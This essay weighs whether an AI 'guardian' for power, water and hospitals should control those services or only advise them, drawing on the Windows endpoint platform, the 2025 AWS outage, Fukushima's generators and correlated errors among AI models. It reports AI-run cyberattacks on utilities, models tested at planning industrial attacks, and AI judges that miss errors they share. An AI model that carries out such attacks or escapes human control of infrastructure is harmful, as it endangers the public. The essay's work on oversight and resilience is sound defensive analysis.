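The larger change, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), Windows itself monitors files, running programs and system settings, and reports relevant events to a security product in user mode. The product determines what is malicious and can have Windows block it. A product outside the kernel can therefore act before the harm is done, which answers part of Yosifovich's objection. If the product crashes, the rest of the computer should keep running.

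Few customers have the new products yet. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's is due in the first quarter of 2027, along with ESET's and a preview of Microsoft's own Defender, and three more companies plan to follow by mid-2027. In *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, Cimpanu (2026) describes the move as partial, and CrowdStrike speaks of using the platform to "augment" its kernel-level protection. Anscombe had predicted this kind of hybrid. It is too early to know how much protection, if any, a product loses when it leaves the kernel.

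Some of the danger remains. A rule that blocked an essential part of Windows could disable a computer even if the security product was working correctly. Microsoft has built in recovery mechanisms in case a product or one of its rules causes trouble at start-up. The products will also share an interface that Microsoft maintains, and a flaw in it could affect all of them.

A guardian could have a similar arrangement with a water company. The company would keep its own control system and give the guardian a small, well-tested interface for asking that system to block a command. The pumps would then keep running if the guardian crashed. The company would also have to limit what the guardian could block and for how long, and let its own staff override it, in case it blocked the wrong commands.

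### Protective work that needs no control

Much of what a guardian might do for essential services requires no control over them. Blocking an attack in progress does require some, because a harmful command may take effect within seconds. But a guardian that could disconnect a waterworks from the internet would not also need to run its pumps, as long as the waterworks could operate offline.

An AI needs only a copy of a piece of software to find flaws in it. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the power grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. Such models could also help people find the parts that an AI protector and essential services share. Anyone arguing that the two could fail together must first show that such parts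 exist.

An AI can also propose a repair and leave others to test and install it. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic started a programme that works roughly this way. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company supplies its models and engineers to firms that already protect utilities, including CrowdStrike, and those firms find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. A separate free service scans open-source software and sends its maintainers reports with suggested fixes. Nobody at Anthropic reviews these reports first, so some may be wrong, but a mistaken report does no damage unless a maintainer acts on it.

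A guardian can also watch a service without being able to control it. A one-way data link uses hardware that can carry information in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at the power station and only a receiver at the other end. A guardian connected to the receiver could monitor pressures, temperatures and alarms and telephone the operators if it detected an attack, but it would have no way to send commands. Language models already tend to run outside the systems that control machinery. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, says companies typically use them in business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

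Robert Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, says in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. This is some evidence that monitoring helps, but it may not account for the whole difference. Dragos sells such monitoring, and organisations that buy it may also have better defences in other ways.

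A one-way link protects a service from a guardian that crashes, but only partly from one that behaves wrongly. Operators might follow bad advice from a guardian they trust, or overlook a danger because it did not report it. CISA also warns that collecting a plant's operating data in one place could help an attacker plan a more precise attack.

### Whether outside advice would come too late

The best argument for giving an AI control is that attackers are becoming too fast for people to act on its advice. In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. The attackers' system compared widely used software before and after each security patch, inferred what flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it against computers without the patch (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully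 automated AI cyberattack*). Google also counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew of them, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, concluded that defenders cannot rely on manual effort and "will have to embrace agentic defense", meaning AI that acts on its own (Mancini, 2026, *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*).

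Attacks of this kind make staged updates riskier. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it and target computers that haven't received it yet, so a week's delay might do more harm than good. But the faulty CrowdStrike file crashed computers so quickly that even an hour's trial on a small group would probably have revealed the problem. Slower faults would need a longer trial, which makes it harder to choose between the risk of a faulty update and the risk of an attack.

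Attackers have also used AI against utilities. In August 2026, US officials warned of an AI-generated script aimed at a control device common in infrastructure, which had played a key role in attacks on American water systems. Around the time those attacks began, Iran-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes both cases. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that hackers had breached more than 100 American water utilities by October.

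More capable attacks may follow. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and three produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts. The strongest American model with downloadable weights did so in only 5.2%. A complete plan is still some way from a successful attack, but Frenos used a fairly simple set-up and thinks a better one would have raised the scores.

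Defenders are using AI as well. The US government is running a six-month trial of cybersecurity and AI tools in Texas water systems, which may lead to a national programme (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). But fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. An earlier Anthropic project found flaws quickly, while verifying and fixing them remained difficult. Utilities often lack staff and money, and testing a change risks interrupting the water or power supply. An outside AI could therefore send a utility good advice much faster than the utility could use it.

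An embedded guardian that installed its own repairs would solve this problem only if it could also test them safely. If it skipped the tests to save time, it would take the same risk as CrowdStrike. It could test repairs quickly on a realistic copy of the control system without endangering the supply, and an outside AI could do the same.

Many of the 2026 attacks also exploited weaknesses that utilities can remove without putting an AI in control. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports Hultquist's view that attackers still mostly go after known problems that nobody has fixed. TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI generated malware* reports that officials advised water companies to disconnect control devices from the internet and install updates promptly. A program that scans the internet for targets can't reach a disconnected device,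 however fast the program is. The damage had also been modest as of August. Some towns had changes in water pressure and precautionary advice to boil water, and Britain's wider power supply was unaffected. Outside advice is most likely to come too late for systems that have to stay connected, or against an attacker far more capable than any seen so far.

### A break-even example

Embedding a protector is worthwhile if

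attacks prevented × harm per attack > shared failures added × harm per shared failure.

The left side should include only attacks that an outside protector would have missed, and the right side only failures that it would not have caused.

Hospital data allow a rough comparison between the harm from bad updates and the harm from cyberattacks. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital onto its downtime procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs $10 million. Suppose that 100 hospitals use the same embedded product, and that a bad update stops all of them for one day. The update causes 100 hospital-days of disruption, compared with about 24 for a typical attack on one hospital, so embedding has to prevent just over four attacks per bad update to break even. If there is one bad update every ten years, embedding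 has to prevent about one attack every two and a half years across all 100 hospitals, which seems well within reach.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions, all of which are invented except for the 24 days:

| What the bad update does | Harm in hospital-days | Attacks that embedding must prevent per bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Stops all 100 hospitals for a day | 100 | 4.2 |
| Does the same, but each lost day does ten times the harm because no hospital can take another's patients | 1,000 (weighted) | 42 |
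| Stops only the first five hospitals, because of a staged rollout | 5 | 0.2 |

With the heavier weighting and one bad update per decade, embedding would have to prevent about four attacks a year, and it is much harder to be confident that it does. A staged rollout makes embedding far easier to justify, provided the fault appears before the update reaches everyone.

Attacks can also strike many hospitals at once. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disabled 50 British hospitals, led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments and cost £92 million over four days, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. If all 50 were down for all four days, they lost 200 hospital-days, twice as many as in the example's one-day outage. Preventing one such attack would make up for two of those outages, unless outside protection, such as earlier patching, could also have prevented it. The number of attacks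 that only an embedded protector can stop is the most important figure in the comparison and the least certain. The Windows redesign may provide some evidence if researchers can compare security products that have left the kernel with ones that still run in it.

For a guardian AI, the most important harm is permanent loss. In the invented example from the first section, 5% of ordinary catastrophes ended in permanent loss, compared with 60% of those in which the guardian failed and took essential services with it. On those figures, embedding the guardian would have to prevent 12 ordinary catastrophes for every joint failure it added just to break even. If services could keep running without the guardian, and the 60% fell to 5%, it would have to prevent only one. A staged rollout could also help, but only if the guardian consisted of separate regional copies, because a change to a single worldwide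 system would reach every service at the same time.

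## The Amazon cloud outage of 2025 and the growing use of AI in essential services

Separate regional copies of a guardian would help only if the regions could run independently. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is similarly divided and rents out computing from 38 regions, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Amazon cloud outage* (2025). On 20 October 2025, a software fault in one of them, US-EAST-1 in Northern Virginia, disrupted banks, hospitals and chatbots on both sides of the Atlantic. The outage showed that AI companies and hospitals already shared some infrastructure, which is relevant to the first premise of the joint-failure argument, that a guardian and essential services would share parts.

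### How redundant software emptied an address record

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that Amazon rents to customers and uses in many of its own services. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. These addresses change constantly as Amazon adds machines or works around broken ones, so Amazon uses software to update them. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that do this. The Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and the Enactor copies each plan into the directory. Three independent Enactors run in separate groups of data centres so that the updates can continue if one fails.

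Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the last one applied, started work, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the newest.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
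4. The fast Enactor, having finished, deleted all plans much older than its own, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put into use.

The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand. The fault was a race condition, meaning that it depended on the order in which programs happened to act. It could not have happened with only one Enactor, because it required one to overtake another. Perrow and Dulac et al. agree that adding backups makes a system more complex, and here that complexity caused the failure the backups were meant to prevent.

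### Fourteen and a half hours of recovery

Amazon repaired the database in under three hours, but the services that depended on it took almost twelve more hours to recover. Times are in Pacific Daylight Time, three hours behind Virginia.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | Programs can no longer connect to DynamoDB in the region |
| 00:38 | Engineers trace the problem to the address records |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools that the engineers need |
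| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the addresses, and customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
| 05:28 | New virtual machines begin to start again, though many requests still fail |
| 09:36 | Engineers turn off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy equipment |
| 13:50 | New virtual machines start normally |
| 14:20 | The last of the main disruptions ends |

Virtual machines, the rented computers on which customers run their programs, kept working if they were already on, but customers had trouble starting new ones. Amazon's management software has to check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and those checks used DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually expired, and a server without one cannot accept new virtual machines. When the database came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many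 that attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming requests and restarted some of the management computers, which cleared the backlog.

The new virtual machines then had to wait for their network settings, which were also backlogged. Another system, which tests equipment and takes faulty items out of service, began using some of these machines before they were properly connected, so its tests failed on healthy equipment. It removed the equipment, put it back when a later test succeeded, and eventually became so overloaded that it switched traffic away from whole groups of data centres. Customers regained capacity when engineers disabled this protection.

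Afterwards Amazon turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also began building limits on how much equipment the safeguard can remove, and a test of how the server-management software recovers. Other services' dependence on the database had been visible for a decade. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure of the same database in September 2015 that also spread to other services in the region.

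### Effects far from Virginia

The outage prompted more than 17 million user reports worldwide, more than any other outage in 2025, according to figures from the company Ookla in TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025). Nation Thailand's *AWS outage shakes digital world, sparks debate over cloud reliance* lists Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority's website among the affected services, and the broadcaster DW adds the messaging app Signal.

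The outage disrupted hospitals in Britain and the United States. Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025) cites a hospital technology chief who said that at least ten National Health Service sites had lost Oracle systems, and staff went back to paper records. Tufts Medicine in Boston had moved its entire digital system, including patient records, to Amazon's cloud in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected* reports that Tufts's systems slowed down, but that Tufts said the outage never compromised care. MedCity News (2026) reports that laboratory results were delayed at Tufts and that Westchester Medical Center in New York lost the call centre and scheduling systems for its physician practices. These disruptions were much milder than a hospital losing power or water.

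Some of the damage spread to other regions through links that customers could not easily have seen. People elsewhere in the world had trouble signing in to Amazon's control panel with certain kinds of account. Redshift, a service for analysing data, could not check some users' credentials in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made it depend on a system in Virginia. Redshift customers whose accounts were stored locally did not have this problem. Customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged.

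Amazon's customer support centre had a backup in another region and switched to it as planned. It still could not help many customers, because a system holding account information was sending invalid answers that locked them out. The designers had arranged for the support centre to bypass that system if its responses failed, but had not allowed for wrong ones. A water company would make the same mistake if it planned only for its AI protector to stop responding, and not for it to give wrong answers.

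### Circular dependence

Amazon's engineers faced a mild version of the circular dependence that Manheim imagined between two network protocols, each needing the other to start. They needed internal tools to finish repairing the database, but the database failure had disabled some of those tools. Temporary fixes at 01:15 broke this circular dependence. Amazon had designed the Enactors to depend on as little as possible so that they could help it recover from any failure. This design guarded against circular dependence but did not prevent a race condition.

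Two systems can need each other every day without being circular in this sense. Telephone masts need electricity, and a power company needs telephones to coordinate repairs. If the masts' batteries outlast the repairs, the company can restore power and the masts can recharge. The danger is that both stop and neither can start alone. Engineers can avoid this by giving one of them a way to start without the other, such as the generators that grid operators keep for a black start.

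AI and essential services now depend on each other. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to managing the American power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications. Participants in a workshop organised by PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, said that water and power also depend on each other, but that their different rules and incentives make cooperation harder. Data centres are using more of both. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers it reasonable to expect them to approach 10% of American electricity use this decade.

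A failure could travel round this loop in either direction. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruptions at data centres could set off cascading failures in other critical systems. A failure could also start in the power grid. Suppose a grid operator used an AI in a distant data centre to plan how to restore power after a blackout. If the blackout outlasted the data centre's backup generators, the AI would stop. Operators who could still make a plan themselves would lose time. If they had lost the skill, or their software didn't work without the AI, they couldn't restore the grid until the data centre had power again, and the data centre would need the grid for that power.

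Utilities could become dependent in this way without choosing to. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control, CISA and its partner agencies report that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise operators to ask suppliers whether a product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and to keep control over turning its AI features on and off. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI will probably replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course.

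### How much control AI has now

"Using AI" can mean three different things. With advice, the AI produces a forecast or recommendation and a person decides what to do. With supervised control, the AI sends commands to equipment, but a person approves them or can stop them in time. With unsupervised control, the commands take effect before anyone could check them. Ordinary automation has run pumps and switches unsupervised for decades, following fixed rules that engineers can read. Handing such decisions to systems that learn from data, and whose reasoning is harder to inspect, is new.

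In most of CISA's examples of established and potential uses, AI gives advice. Predictive models alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble or estimate when a machine will need maintenance. The examples come closest to unsupervised control in some modern local controllers, which run small, pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Such a controller may act without human approval, but its role is far more limited than that of a general-purpose AI running a city's water supply.

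The best figures on AI use in essential services are for electricity. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage assets and plan, and 54% to develop the grid. Only 23% used it in daily operations, such as forecasting demand. Operators were wary of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice. Even the most mature applications were not in large-scale use in the United States. Use has probably grown since then, and it could grow further with virtual power plants, which are networks of home batteries, electric cars and thermostats that software coordinates to support the grid. With millions of devices, people could not approve each adjustment. CSIS cites a US Energy Department projection that virtual power plants could meet 10–20% of peak demand by 2030.

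There is less evidence of AI use in water services. The engineering consultancy West Yost says that generative AI, which produces text and other content, is spreading quickly among utilities with few rules to guide its use. According to a column in Water Online (2026), fear is keeping utilities from useful tools, so adoption is presumably uneven. Neither source shows that AI commonly operates pumps or treatment works.

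In medicine, Pendleton and colleagues point to better diagnosis. An AI that helps with diagnosis is only giving advice as long as a clinician decides on the treatment. The Amazon outage slowed or stopped records, laboratory results and appointments, so hospitals' dependence on shared clouds is easier to document than their dependence on AI.

In the German expert assessment *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report the use of AI in food systems, supply chains and water distribution. Pendleton and colleagues mention its use to track supply chains in real time. It is unclear how often such software orders or reroutes food without a person's approval.

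In communications, AI helps emergency call centres classify incoming reports, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. Sorting calls formally counts as advice, but it can determine who gets help first.

The HSToday article, an opinion piece without figures, argues that operators gradually get so used to following an AI tool's recommendations that the tool makes the decisions in practice, and nobody records the change. CISA describes a similar danger, in which staff who rely heavily on AI overlook problems the AI misses and lose the skills to run equipment manually. A utility might therefore report that people supervise its AI even though they approve nearly everything it suggests. The survey figures for power cannot show whether this happens, because they cover what operators use AI for and not how often they overrule it.

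### Official limits on AI control

Under the guidance from CISA and its partners, AI would have far too little control to run services by itself. The guidance says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Its reasons include that AI can produce plausible but false information, and that it can make actions depend more closely on one another, which raises the risk of cascading failure. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem may escalate before anyone notices it.

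The agencies also ask operators to prepare for the AI's failure. Operators should set a minimum performance level below which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should know how to bypass or replace the AI and practise checking its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Involving staff in decisions also keeps them trained for an emergency.

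All of this is voluntary, and utilities advised to keep a manual fallback may not have one. The advice fits a wider change in American policy. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) describes the government's move away from a cybersecurity strategy of preventing every disruption and towards one of coping with disruptions.

### What AI and essential services already share

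The cloud is the clearest dependency that an AI protector and essential services share. The companies that operate ChatGPT and Perplexity reported disruptions on the same day as the banks and hospitals, according to Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025). Staff who turned to a chatbot for help with the outage might have found that it was down too. An AI protector already running in US-EAST-1 might have kept running, because existing virtual machines did. But it could not have reached data it stored in DynamoDB there, and for hours it could not reliably have started more copies of itself.

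Shared models and suppliers are a second kind of link between services. Schön and colleagues argue that when a few companies supply the models and platforms for many sectors, otherwise unconnected services become vulnerable to the same failures. This is a reasonable inference from market concentration, but it is not a measurement of how often different AI systems make the same mistakes.

The need for specialised models may instead lead utilities to use separate ones, because their equipment differs. Schön and colleagues interviewed an expert from a company that makes waste-sorting robots. The company had tried to build a single model that understood every kind of waste, and found the effort very costly. Another waste-robotics expert said that a model trained at one plant did not work at a second plant fairly close by. Two interviews about waste sorting are weak evidence, however, and more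 general AI could remove the need for local versions.

Nobody knows exactly how much the services share, because few of the necessary lists exist. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy report of August 2026, notes that the United States does not formally recognise the AI sector as critical infrastructure and so has no map of the sector's assets. Lee says industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring the security of their control systems. CISA's guidance asks each operator to keep an inventory of its AI components and everything that relies on them. Combining those inventories across sectors would provide much of the list that the first premise requires.

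The evidence so far supports a modest version of that premise. AI and essential services share clouds, and they probably share models and suppliers too, though nobody has measured how much. The worst joint failure would happen if one AI controlled power, water, food, medicine and communications together, but that is still a prediction, and there is no sign of it now.

### Reliability on ordinary days

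People who favour more AI and larger clouds can reply that existing services fail too. CSIS reports that interruptions on the American grid have increased over the past decade, as equipment ages and extreme weather puts more strain on it. AI can forecast demand and storms more precisely, which lets utilities trim trees near vulnerable lines and send out repair crews in advance. It can also calculate how much power a line can safely carry in the current weather, so operators need not rely on the fixed, cautious limit they have traditionally used. Even data centres can help if they use less power when the grid is short of it. The Water Online column makes a similar case for water, where pipes are old and experienced workers are retiring. A utility that rejected AI for fear of a rare disaster could leave its customers with more ordinary failures.

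Large clouds have a similar advantage. The automation that failed at Amazon normally routes traffic around broken machines without anyone noticing, and few hospitals could afford as many spare computers and specialists. The fault was rare, and Amazon had a team working on it immediately.

However, as the basic sum showed for a guardian, a more reliable system can still make simultaneous failures more common. Suppose that a hospital with its own computers loses them for 20 hours a year, while a hospital on a shared cloud loses them for only five. (Both figures are invented.) Each hospital gains by moving to the cloud. Now take two neighbouring hospitals that count on sending patients to each other. If their own computers fail independently, both are down together for an average of

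20 hours × (20 ÷ 8,760) ≈ 0.046 hours,

or less than three minutes a year. On the shared cloud they are down together for the full five hours, about 110 times as long. For most patients the cloud is still the better choice, because an ordinary failure at one hospital is much more common. For a patient who needs the second hospital when the first has failed, it is worse.

The two aims do not always conflict. A hospital can use the cloud every day and keep paper procedures for outages, as the British sites did. A grid can use AI forecasts and still have its operators regularly work without them. Such arrangements require money and staff time. Pendleton and colleagues want utilities to build in resilience now, while companies are still investing heavily in AI and can absorb the expense. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating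 cyber threats they have struggled with ever since.

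## Backups that fail together: Fukushima, multi-version software and AI models

Paper records can stand in for a failed cloud service because they work without computers. A backup that depends on the same things as the main system gives much less protection, as the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station showed. The station had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors, but within an hour of an earthquake only one was still supplying power.

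### Thirteen generators and one wave

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of its cooling systems need electricity to run or be controlled. When the magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, three of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors were operating, and they shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the station off from the power grid. The designers had planned for this, and the diesel generators started, except for one that was out of service for maintenance. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the station had so far responded as its designers intended.

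About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami that ran 14–15 metres up the shore overwhelmed defences built for 5.5 metres.

| Power supply | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Lines from the grid | The earthquake damaged the lines and the equipment at both ends |
| Ten water-cooled generators | The tsunami wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled them, and flooded some of the generators and their electrical equipment |
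| Air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 | The generators apparently escaped damage, but water ruined their switchgear in a basement |
| Air-cooled generator at Unit 6 | It kept running |
| Batteries | Flooding cut off battery power at Units 1, 2 and 4 within about 15 minutes, while Units 3 and 5 kept theirs |

Backups can fail together when each needs a part exposed to the same hazard. Although each reactor had at least two generators, most of the 13 relied on pumps at the same shoreline, and much of their equipment stood on low floors that one wave could flood. The station's owner, TEPCO, had later added air-cooled generators to make the backups more varied. These had their own fuel systems and could run without seawater. At Units 2 and 4 this was not enough, because the switchgear carrying their power to the reactors was below ground. Unit 6's air-cooled generator stood in a separate building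 on higher ground, and enough of its electrical equipment survived to deliver the power.

About 16 hours after Unit 5 lost power, a cable link let Unit 6's generator supply both reactors, and operators brought them to a safe, cold state. The links connected the reactors only in pairs, so this generator could not supply Units 1 to 4. Overheating damaged the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings.

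New generators did not solve the problem. The *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) by INPO, an American nuclear industry body, describes how portable generators began to arrive that evening. Flooding had damaged so much of the station's wiring that workers could not simply plug them in. Forty people dragged a cable weighing more than a ton through debris to reach one usable set of pumps at Unit 2. They connected it the next afternoon, and six minutes later an explosion at Unit 1 damaged both the cable and the generator.

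TEPCO could have known about the danger. After a flood at the French Blayais plant in 1999, European countries strengthened their plants against extreme events, and Japanese operators knew about it (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). Moving the emergency generators and batteries out of the water's reach was among the steps that could have prevented a major accident.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers have a simple way to include shared causes when they estimate the value of a backup. In the beta-factor model, a share β (beta) of each component's failures comes from causes that strike every component in the group. The remaining failures are independent. If each of two backups has a probability p of failing, the probability that both fail is about

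βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so both backups fail about one time in 10,000. If they were fully independent, they would both fail one time in a million. The 10% overlap makes joint failure about a hundred times more likely, and shared causes account for over 99% of it.

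A third backup of the same kind barely helps, because it leaves the βp term unchanged. Reducing β from 10% to 1% helps much more, lowering the chance of joint failure to about one in 91,000. At Fukushima, one dry switchgear room for an air-cooled generator would have helped more than several extra generators on the shore.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its risk handbook that the beta-factor model ignores causes that affect only some of the components. American plants now mostly use fuller versions, which estimate separately how often two, three or more components fail together. Those estimates need records of past failures, and the NRC still considers the beta-factor model useful where such information is scarce, as it certainly would be for a guardian. Even a well-measured β can mislead, because decades of records from a site that has never flooded don't show what a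 flood would do.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software can fail because of a mistake in its design as well as from outside events such as floods and power cuts, and an identical copy has the same mistake. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed multi-version programming to address this. Several teams write separate programs for the same task, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, the other programs will outvote a faulty one.

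In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether mistakes in separately written programs were unrelated. Students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

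Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but that angle may be either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson had used a specification that had already been debugged in an earlier experiment, and they did not think it had caused these faults.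 They concluded that the assumption of independence was false for this problem, but did not claim that it was false for every problem or that multi-version programming was useless.

The conclusion started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, objected that the method required strict rules to keep programming teams apart and control what they were told. He argued in *Software fault tolerance* that the experiment measured only a "casual programming process" and the skills of "classroom programmers". His own group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found few identical faults in six programs for landing an airliner, each written in a different language.

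Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and that his group had also used students. They said that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The Los Angeles group had not tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics did, using 20 programs written under rules close to the ones Avizienis wanted, and found that the failures were not independent. That largely settles the question of independence in Knight and Leveson's favour. Nobody in the dispute had compared loose and strict rules on the same problem, so stricter rules might still reduce the number of shared failures.

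Forty years later, researchers repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding tools from five companies, which produced 69 programs in three languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the results with those of 1986:

| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
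|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI programs failed less often than the students' programs, but in Pascal and Rust they failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The observed totals are almost the same in all three languages. This suggests that the AI tools' programs failed on the same few inputs whatever the language, and that changing the language did little to stop them failing together. However, these results come from only one small programming problem.

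### How much a partly independent backup is worth

Defenders of multi-version systems can rightly reply that a backup does not have to be fully independent to be worth having. In the beta-factor example, the second backup still cuts the chance of losing everything from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. When β is much larger than p, a second backup reduces the risk by a factor of about 1/β.

Knight and Leveson's programs each failed on average about once in 1,400 inputs, while groups of three that voted failed about once in 25,000, an improvement of more than 17 times. If their failures had been independent, three programs of this quality would have failed together only about once in a million inputs. In the NASA-led study, voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of 30.

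The danger is in relying on the larger, imaginary gain. An operator who believed that two AI systems would fail together once in a million years might scrap hand pumps that they might have kept if they had known the true figure was once in 10,000 years.

### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Companies train their language models on overlapping text and with similar methods, so there is good reason to expect shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured them in more than 350 models. Using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, they checked how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

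When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, which had 71 models and about 14,000 questions. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, mostly with more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement isn't specific to AI, because a well-written exam question contains a tempting wrong answer that would also mislead many people. The percentages are not values of β, since they leave out questions that only one of the models got wrong.

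Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. On the first leaderboard, once the researchers had allowed for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on errors only about two percentage points more than models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

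AI models that make the same mistakes are also less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same error.

Studies from 2026 mostly found that different AI models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 events. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. For human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A guardian would have to forecast threats that nobody has seen before, and if it missed one, a second AI might well miss it too.

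*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select it. Disagreement could still be used to flag questions for a person to check, although with 15 models many of the flags would be false alarms.

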